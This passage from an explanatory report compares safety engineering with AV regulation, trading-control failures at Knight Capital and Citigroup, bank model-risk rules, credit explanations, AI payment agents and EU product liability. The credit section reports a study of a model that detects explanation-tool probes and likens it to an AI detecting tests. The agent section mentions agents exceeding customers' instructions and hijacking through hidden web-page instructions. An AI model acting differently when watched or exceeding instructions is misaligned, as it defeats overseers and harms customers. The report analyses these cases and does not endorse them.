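The main complaint is that NHTSA might never read these documents, because a maker would have to show its safety case only "upon request". Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that nothing in the bill requires makers to submit safety cases routinely. An unread safety case can still help investigators after an accident, as the Nimrod's did, but it gives a company less reason to find its own mistakes before one happens.

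The law firm Sidley notes in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that American vehicle standards must be objective, but the bill's competencies depend on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficiently". A company and a regulator could disagree about whether a car responds "appropriately" to a bus, and a court might find the rule too vague to enforce. NHTSA is working on its own requirements, which would test specific driving abilities, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test with a school bus would be easier to enforce than a general duty, though a car could pass it and still respond badly to a bus on a busy street.

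If the bill had been law in August 2025, Waymo would have needed a safety case for its new release, assuming a change in how cars predict other road users counts as a new "version". The case would have had to explain how the cars respond to school buses. NHTSA could have requested it in October, compared it with the Atlanta video and asked why the argument was wrong. But the agency would have had no reason to ask for it in August, before any car had passed a bus, and the bill doesn't require the company to name the person who approved it.

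## What has safety engineering changed in financial services?

American stockbrokers have faced a stricter duty than carmakers since 2011. A federal rule requires the chief executive of each broker with direct access to the stock markets to certify the firm's trading controls every year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

When something fails in finance, people lose money or lenders refuse them credit they would have repaid, but the failure seldom injures anyone physically. Product liability law rarely covers purely financial loss, so victims depend mostly on contracts and financial regulation. Trading errors spread much faster than most errors in medicine or transport, because software can make thousands of trades before anyone reads the first warning. Stopping the software is usually safer than it is in medicine, but it doesn't undo the trades a firm has already made.

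### Two vocabularies for similar work

Bankers and traders talk about controls and model risk more often than hazards, but much of the work is familiar.

| Safety engineering | Finance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Risk or exposure | A firm holds more shares than it can afford |
| Hard limit | Pre-trade control or hard block | Software rejects any order above $10 million |
| Runtime monitor | Automated monitoring with a kill switch | A separate program cuts off a system that trades too much |
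| Operational design domain | Intended or permitted use | A bank uses a credit model for car loans only |
| Verification and validation | Model validation | Independent staff compare predicted defaults with real ones |
| Residual risk | Risk within the firm's appetite | Directors accept a possible loss of $5 million a day |
| Safety case | Written controls and certification | The chief executive certifies that the controls meet the rule |

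The last pair is the loosest match because a safety case must include an argument that the evidence is good enough, whereas an executive can sign a certificate without seeing one.

The two fields also start from different losses. US regulators describe model risk mainly in terms of harm to the bank, such as financial loss and errors in its accounts. If a credit model wrongly refuses 1,000 reliable borrowers, the bank loses a little profit on each, but some of them may lose a home. A team using STPA could list the wrongful refusals as a loss in their own right. In banking, harm to borrowers falls mostly under consumer law.

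### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

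In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The programmers meant it to replace old code called Power Peg, and they reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody noticed, and no written procedure required a second person to check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders that it had already filled.

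Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to a failure, but here that version contained the fault.

In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and unwanted short positions worth $3.15 billion in 74 others. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings.

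Knight's failure involved no learned component, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply. Knight's duties were also clear enough for the SEC to list each breach. But the SEC's order was against the firm alone. Its chief executive had certified in March 2012 that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this wording was an unintentional drafting error that he didn't notice.

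### Which controls would have stopped it?

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) had applied to Knight for about a year. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, that have the wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year.

| Control | What Knight had | Likely effect on 1 August |
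|---|---|---|
| Second person checks the installation | No such requirement | Prevents the failure |
| Alerts that reach someone able to act | 97 emails that nobody acted on | Gives staff up to 89 minutes to prevent it |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | None | Stops the duplicates almost at once |
| Firm-wide capital limit that blocks orders | Limits with no automatic link to order entry | Stops trading early |
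| Cap on the price of each order | A 9.5% cap that didn't cover these orders | Little |
| Kill switch with clear instructions for using it | No procedure | Cuts the loss, depending on how fast staff act |

Knight came close to having a working safeguard. The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a capital limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

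A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran, so a kill switch would have reduced its losses even if Knight had been slow to use it. Several US exchanges introduced their own kill switches after the failure.

Exchange circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, would have helped less. They do little to protect a firm from its own mistake, though they protect the rest of the market. In 2012 the breakers for individual shares didn't operate during the first 15 minutes of the day. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC counted 37 of them that moved by more than 10% while Knight made most of the trades. Today's breakers act sooner, typically when a large company's share price moves 5% from its recent average. A pause for the whole market requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, which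 was unlikely here because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight changed only what would prevent the same problem from recurring. Waymo did much the same at first, fixing one cause at a time when its cars entered closed lanes.

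### Citigroup's error ten years later

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of index units, so the system created an order to sell about 58 million units, worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the bank's controls handled the order.

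| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the system created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on entry to the trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to an algorithm to sell over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. A European share index had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

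These controls worked far better than Knight's, since 99.7% of the order was never sold. But this was partly because the algorithm had scheduled the sales across the whole day and had only just started.

The controls that depended on people worked poorly. The order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only 18 visible at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The system let the trader dismiss the others without reading them, and the trader did. The team that usually watched such trades was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

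One of the hard blocks was also set too high. It stopped any order above $2 billion in a single company's shares, but the basket contained orders for 349 companies, averaging $1.27 billion each. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. Even then, 349 orders just under the limit could in theory total $87 billion, so the bank also needed a limit on the whole basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013.

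Citigroup therefore knew of both the hazard and the remedy. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the London firm's trading controls since 2018. It found that the firm tested each system separately but not the path of an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

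### How banks check their models

Model risk management addresses a problem that order limits don't: a bank may rely on a wrong estimate, such as a borrower's chance of default. US regulators set out the modern approach in guidance in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main elements.

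Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which applicants for car loans will default. It first adds the model to an inventory of all its models, with enough detail to judge the risks. The inventory also helps staff find models that share the same data and could all go wrong together.

People with the right expertise then validate the model, usually before the bank uses it. They check whether its design and assumptions make sense and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would seldom produce more than about 230. If 290 borrowers defaulted, either the model was wrong or something had affected many borrowers at once, such as a recession, and the validators would have to find out which. The bank monitors the model by repeating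 such comparisons for as long as the model is in use.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff needed that influence when the bank changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model.

The 2026 guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, has little force of its own. It says regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

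The guidance also leaves out some of the systems discussed here. It doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, so it would not have covered Knight's router. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional learned model for car loans but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends a decision. The Federal Reserve tells banks to use their general risk management practices to determine the controls for anything left out.

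Bankers disagree about what this means. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks must now work out their own controls for AI agents. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that other rules still apply to what banks do with AI. Both are right, since a bank remains answerable for the results, but an examiner has less guidance to cite when asking why it skipped a particular check.

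The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and suggests that banks strengthen their controls as the possible consequences of failure increase. It notes that a simple agent with permission to make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is consistent with safety engineering, in which the hazard depends on what a system can do.

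The OCC's framework covers named owners, human oversight, testing and ways to suspend an agent, but it sets no requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners were already asking about kill switches in routine inspections, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own list of questions and risk levels in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Orrick (2026) reported in May that the federal agencies also planned to ask banks for information about generative and agentic AI, and might use the answers to write new guidance.

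Some politicians want more oversight. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

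### Britain names a person

British regulators rely more on individual accountability. Since 2016 the most senior people at a bank have needed regulatory approval for their roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in an area one of them manages, the regulator can penalise that person if it proves they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The PRA's principles for model risk, in force since May 2024, use this system. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects each of these banks to make one senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles' definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover language models. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar checks for important rule-based software.

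Regulators have enforced these personal duties after a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. The PRA asked whether he had checked that the supplier was ready, but did not require him to have foreseen the particular faults. A safety engineer would ask for a similar check from the person responsible for a claim in a safety case.

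Such cases are rare, and both notices about Citigroup's error penalise only the firm. It is also unclear what would count as reasonable steps for a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before their firms use AI. Without an answer, managers might reject useful systems out of caution, or excuse carelessness by saying they did what everyone else did.

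A named manager who has the title but not the power to stop a release can also become a moral crumple zone. But unlike the safety driver in Uber's test car, a senior manager usually has time to think, access to the evidence and some control over the budget.

### Giving a refused applicant the true reasons

American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit since the 1970s. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle applicants to the specific main reasons, which must be factors the lender actually used. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the lender's pass mark. In April 2026, federal agencies withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), but that did not change this duty.

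The reasons are easy to find with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

A learned model may combine factors in ways that give no single ranking of their importance. In an invented example, an applicant needs 665 points and a typical successful applicant scores 700. The model deducts 25 points for a short credit history and 40 points for having both a new job and a high credit card balance, but nothing for either of those alone. An applicant with all three scores 635 and is refused. The main reason for the refusal depends on how the factors are compared. The short history is the only one that lowers a typical score by itself, but removing it would raise this applicant's score only to 660, while removing either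 of the other two would raise it to 675, which is enough for approval.

| Method | Short history | New job | High card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor to a typical applicant | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each factor from this applicant | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Average over every order of adding the factors | 25 | 20 | 20 |

The last row uses Shapley values, the game theory method behind the popular explanation tool SHAP, and lists the short history first. But a longer history would have raised the score only to 660, which would still have meant a refusal, while paying off the card would have raised it to 675. Although all three rows describe the model correctly, the applicant could learn what would have changed the decision only from the middle one.

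In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found similar disagreements in practice when they compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including German credit records. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, and sometimes about whether a factor had helped or harmed. A lender that tried several methods could therefore choose the most convenient explanation.

A dishonest lender could go further and hide a model's discrimination from these tools. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by gender on the German data but could make SHAP and another popular tool, LIME, attribute its decisions to an innocuous factor. Both tools feed the model altered applications and measure how its output changes. Many altered applications look unlike any real person's, so the model could detect them and respond without discriminating. Validators who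 rely on such tools face much the same problem as testers whose AI model can detect when it is being tested.

A 2022 study by the research group FinRegLab and Stanford academics, however, found that some explanation tools identified the factors behind a lending model's decisions fairly reliably, though quality varied. Lenders can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a model that people can read directly. When the credit scoring company FICO set a public challenge in 2018, a team from Duke University built such a model that was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. A lender that picks an opaque model for a very small gain in accuracy should be able to say why the gain was worth weaker explanations.

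A bank can test its explanations for refusing applications before it uses them. It could change the factors cited as reasons in a sample of refused applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change. It could also retrain the model on slightly different data and check whether applicants get the same reasons. If a third of the reasons changed, the bank would have good grounds to doubt the explanations.

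### Who pays when an AI agent moves the money?

Some customers now let AI agents pay bills and make purchases for them. Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its customers' accounts. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that he cited security risks. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately confirm this.

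The banks also want customers to bear some of the losses. By late November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had tightened their rules on outside access to accounts and were warning customers that they could be liable for an AI agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

US law limits a consumer's loss to $50 if a thief uses a stolen bank card and the consumer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and a bank's contract can't remove that protection. The protection covers only unauthorised transfers, though. If a customer gives someone else a card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Business customers don't have this protection, so their liability depends more on their contracts.

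If a customer tells an agent to pay a $120 electricity bill and it sends $1,200, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment by giving the agent's maker a password. The customer could reply that the permission covered only $120. If a criminal took control of the agent through instructions hidden on a web page, the customer would probably have a stronger case, because the customer never gave the criminal access. Courts have not settled how the old exception applies to software.

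The customer is usually the least able to prevent such a mistake. The agent's maker can train and test it, and the bank can cap its spending or require the customer to confirm any new payee. By safety engineers' order of priority, JPMorgan's block on outside agents is better than a warning about liability, but the block also stops customers from using agents that work well.

Since October 2024, British law has usually required the sending and receiving banks to split the cost of refunding customers whom fraudsters trick into making certain bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives both banks a reason to prevent fraud. The rule doesn't cover mistakes an AI agent makes when no fraud is involved, but lawmakers could split those losses similarly between the bank and the agent's maker.

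Payment companies have started by improving their records. Under a protocol that Google published in September 2025, customers digitally sign a "mandate" specifying what an agent may buy, and the record stays with the payment. If the customer authorises $120 and the agent pays $1,200, nobody can reasonably blame the customer's instructions. A vague mandate, such as one to book "a cheap flight to Rome", is less helpful. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with two changes and an overnight wait, the customer, the agent's maker and the bank can still disagree about who made the mistake.

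## How does the law use engineering evidence when an AI system causes harm?

Payment companies keep a record of what a customer told an AI agent to buy, so that someone can later prove who made a mistake. Courts need similar evidence when an AI system injures a person, but the maker usually holds most of it. For example, a patient who receives an overdose can get her medical notes, while the hazard analysis, test results and update history are in the maker's files. Her compensation may depend on whether a court can make the maker produce them.

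### What a victim has to prove

English law gives an injured patient two main claims against a manufacturer. One is negligence, where the patient must prove that the manufacturer took too little care over a risk it should have foreseen when the product left its control. Burton and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may take a known risk if people want the product, it is as safe as it can be made at reasonable cost, and the danger is not out of proportion to the benefits.

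The other claim, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, requires no proof of fault. The patient must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act, which implemented a 1985 European directive, is poorly suited to learned components. It probably covers software only if the maker supplies it in a physical form, which would exclude a program that a hospital runs over the internet. The maker also escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, and a patient can hardly prove what a system that keeps learning was like when it was sold. The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

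European judges had already made defects easier to prove in some cases. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court on pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. Courts could treat such a pacemaker as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The same reasoning should apply to software, since every copy of a version is identical, but a patient still needs figures on how often that version fails.

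### Why replacing staff can save an employer money

An employer who replaces a worker with a program is no longer automatically liable for careless mistakes in that job, because a program cannot commit a civil wrong. The victim can still sue, but must prove that the employer chose, maintained or monitored the system carelessly. Burton and colleagues think a user who follows the maker's guidance will rarely be at fault.

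Suppose a hospital's doctors make ten negligent dosing errors a year, each of which costs the hospital £100,000 in compensation. The hospital then gives the dosing decisions to a program that makes 14 errors a year, all of which would be negligent if a doctor made them. The hospital itself is at fault in only two, so its compensation bill falls from £1 million to £200,000, although four more patients are injured each year.

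Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that the law encourages a new technology only if the technology is safer than what it replaces. They propose that the law treat an autonomous system as a person only to make its user liable for harm, as an employer would be. The system would have no rights and own no property. In the example, the hospital would pay £1.4 million and have a financial reason to keep its doctors.

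The proposal works best when a machine takes over a job that people used to do, because a court can then compare the machine with a person, for example by asking whether a competent doctor would have given the same dose. It is harder to apply to a system that updates a score for every patient in a hospital every 15 minutes, because no employee ever did that job. Britain's rule that insurers must pay for crashes caused by self-driving vehicles doesn't require this comparison, but it applies only to vehicles.

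### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, strengthens claims against makers. It applies to products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules.

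| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Status disputed | A product, unless it is free, open-source and non-commercial |
| The maker's records | Left to national procedure | The maker must disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible |
| Proof of defect | The victim proves it | The victim proves it, but courts must sometimes presume it |
| Defects that arise after sale | The maker is usually not liable | The maker is liable if software or a missing safety update under its control is to blame |
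| Losses covered | Death, injury, and property damage above €500 | The same without the €500 threshold, plus medically recognised psychological harm and loss of personal data |

A maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can send updates. For most AI systems, the maker could therefore be responsible for keeping the software safe for years. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after release.

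The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it doesn't help a borrower wrongly refused credit by a model or a customer whose AI agent overpays a bill. It also excludes damage to property used only for work.

Victims must still prove a defect, their loss and the link between them, but a court presumes the defect if the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the court accepts that the product was defective, it presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the victim need only show that they are likely, and the court must then presume them. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

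### When the hazard log is missing

Suppose the maker of the blood thinner program first sells it in Germany in January 2027, and the woman with failing kidneys sues. Her notes show her kidney test, the dose and the bleed, which should make her claim plausible. The court orders the maker to produce its hazard log, a running record of the hazards its engineers found and what they did about each.

| What the court learns | Likely effect |
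|---|---|
| The log lists kidney failure, the program caps the dose, and its records show that the hospital entered another patient's kidney test | The maker has good evidence that the program was not defective |
| The log lists kidney failure, but nobody added a cap | The woman can prove the defect from the maker's own record |
| The maker has a log but doesn't produce it | The court presumes a defect |
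| The maker never kept a log | The court presumes a defect if a safety law required the log |

A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so a maker that never wrote a log has not withheld one. But EU medical device law already requires makers to document how they manage risk, and failing to do so should also lead to a presumption of defect. For a product with no such requirement, the woman would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and would need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar bleeds at other hospitals.

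Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so the court would presume causation once it accepted that there was a defect. The maker could try to rebut this presumption by showing that another medicine caused the bleed.

The maker could also try the state-of-the-art defence, which the new directive keeps. The test is what anyone could have discovered with existing knowledge, and doctors have long known that failing kidneys clear some drugs slowly. It is therefore no defence that the maker's own team never looked. Knowledge that emerges after the sale also counts, for as long as the maker controls the product. The defence succeeds only when nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the case Matthias described, and the victim may then have to bear the loss.

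The maker may try to recover some of the money from others, but the nurse's confirmation of the dose doesn't reduce what the maker owes the woman. This makes it harder for a maker to use hospital staff as a liability sink.

The new rules do less to promote technology neutrality. Burton and colleagues warned that strengthening claims against makers would not correct the incentive for users to replace staff. Makers will probably raise prices to cover some of their insurance costs, but a hospital that trains its nurses badly may pay the same price as a careful one.

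### Which countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having completed theirs. It reports no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

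A victim in a country that is late in adopting the directive may have to rely on the old national law for now, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The finished laws will also differ between countries. Finland plans to keep denying makers the state-of-the-art defence, which would make them liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for victims to show excessive difficulty, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

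### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

American juries already decide cases on engineering evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts speed to the traffic. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

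Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. For years the company said it did not have the detailed data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist who recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the collision. Tesla found that copy on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything.

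The two sides also disagreed about where Autopilot should have been available. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering on highways with controlled access, which safety engineers would call its operational design domain, but left drivers to enforce this limit. McGee could therefore use automatic steering on a road that ended at a junction. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they designed them for. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have done this with the car's location data.

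Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he admitted that he wasn't watching the road. But he testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In the opinion sending the case to trial, the judge mentioned a staged 2016 Tesla video, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The video included a statement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

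On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million for its share of the victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary by defence lawyers, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Only the driver faced criminal charges after the Uber crash in Tempe, but a civil jury can divide fault between a careless driver and the company that made carelessness more likely.

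Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That objection has some force, because a jury looking back at one crash can easily name a feature that would have prevented it, but it is weaker when a safety agency recommended the feature two years earlier.

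Under the new European rules, a driver's carelessness would not reduce what the carmaker owed to a bystander, so Tesla could have had to pay the full compensation, about $129 million on the Florida jury's figures. But European courts seldom award punitive damages and generally award less for injuries.

### Engineering duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to do much of the work that produces evidence, but it does not give anyone a right to compensation.

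| Duty on the maker | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Find, assess and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance | Check that training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Technical documentation | Record the design, tests and known limits before sale |
| Event logs | Build the system to record its operation automatically |
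| Instructions | Tell users what the system is for and when it may fail |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and warn them about automation bias |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test performance and make the system cope with faults, for example with a fail-safe plan |

These duties match most of the methods of safety engineering, though the Act doesn't require makers to combine the evidence into a safety case. The duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the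 amendment also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and lets the Commission limit the Act where other product laws contain similar requirements.

The delay affects victims because a breach of a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect. Until the high-risk duties apply, a victim can't use a breach of them to obtain that presumption. A patient can still rely on medical device law, but the makers of many other systems have no equivalent duty to keep a hazard log.

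The time limits for suing and for keeping logs are also poorly matched. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act requires makers and users to keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. A hospital that kept logs for only six months could delete the record of a fatal recommendation before the family learned that software was involved.

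### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people sue users as well as makers, and claim for harms, such as discrimination, that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

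The centrist parties that support the Commission's president split on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI the same way. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

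Neither comparison fits the gap very well. The Product Liability Directive will soon treat software as a product, much like a phone charger, so makers of defective AI products will be liable for physical injuries despite the withdrawal. The AI Act sets rules for companies to prevent harm but doesn't provide compensation for people who suffer it. The withdrawal most hurts people who have a claim against a careless user, or whose loss is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. One example is a job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects.

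### Does the law reward writing things down?

A maker can use its records to rebut a presumption of defect, prove that the product met its legal requirements, and show that an accident began with someone else's mistake. Without records, it may have to defend a five-year-old version of its software from memory. Records don't guarantee success, because the new directive makes even a careful company liable for a defective product.

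A defendant can also lose a case because of its records, for example if its log lists kidney failure but no cap. According to Electrek, the Tesla jury saw internal company evidence. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with a company's own lawyers from disclosure. This could lead engineers and lawyers to discuss the worst hazards by phone instead of in writing. Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees had already described companies that avoided looking for hazards.

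The new European rules make it riskier for companies to withhold records. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce complains in its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from speculative requests for evidence. The complaint suggests that businesses expect to document more. Withholding records is becoming riskier in America too. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a Florida case about impact tests on the underside of a Tesla has asked the court for sanctions that would end the case, claiming that the company repeatedly refused to hand over records.

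A company's incentive to record hazards therefore depends on the product. The maker of a medical device must keep a hazard log anyway, so it gains little by leaving a hazard out and may lose the case if it does. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may have no such duty, and can still hope that a victim will fail to show that a defect was likely. Courts are also better at detecting a missing log than a useless one. A company that fears disclosure could write hundreds of pages that rate every hazard "low" and every control "adequate", just as the Nimrod's safety case rated the hazard that proved fatal "Tolerable". A judge would need an engineer's help to see that nobody had done the analysis.
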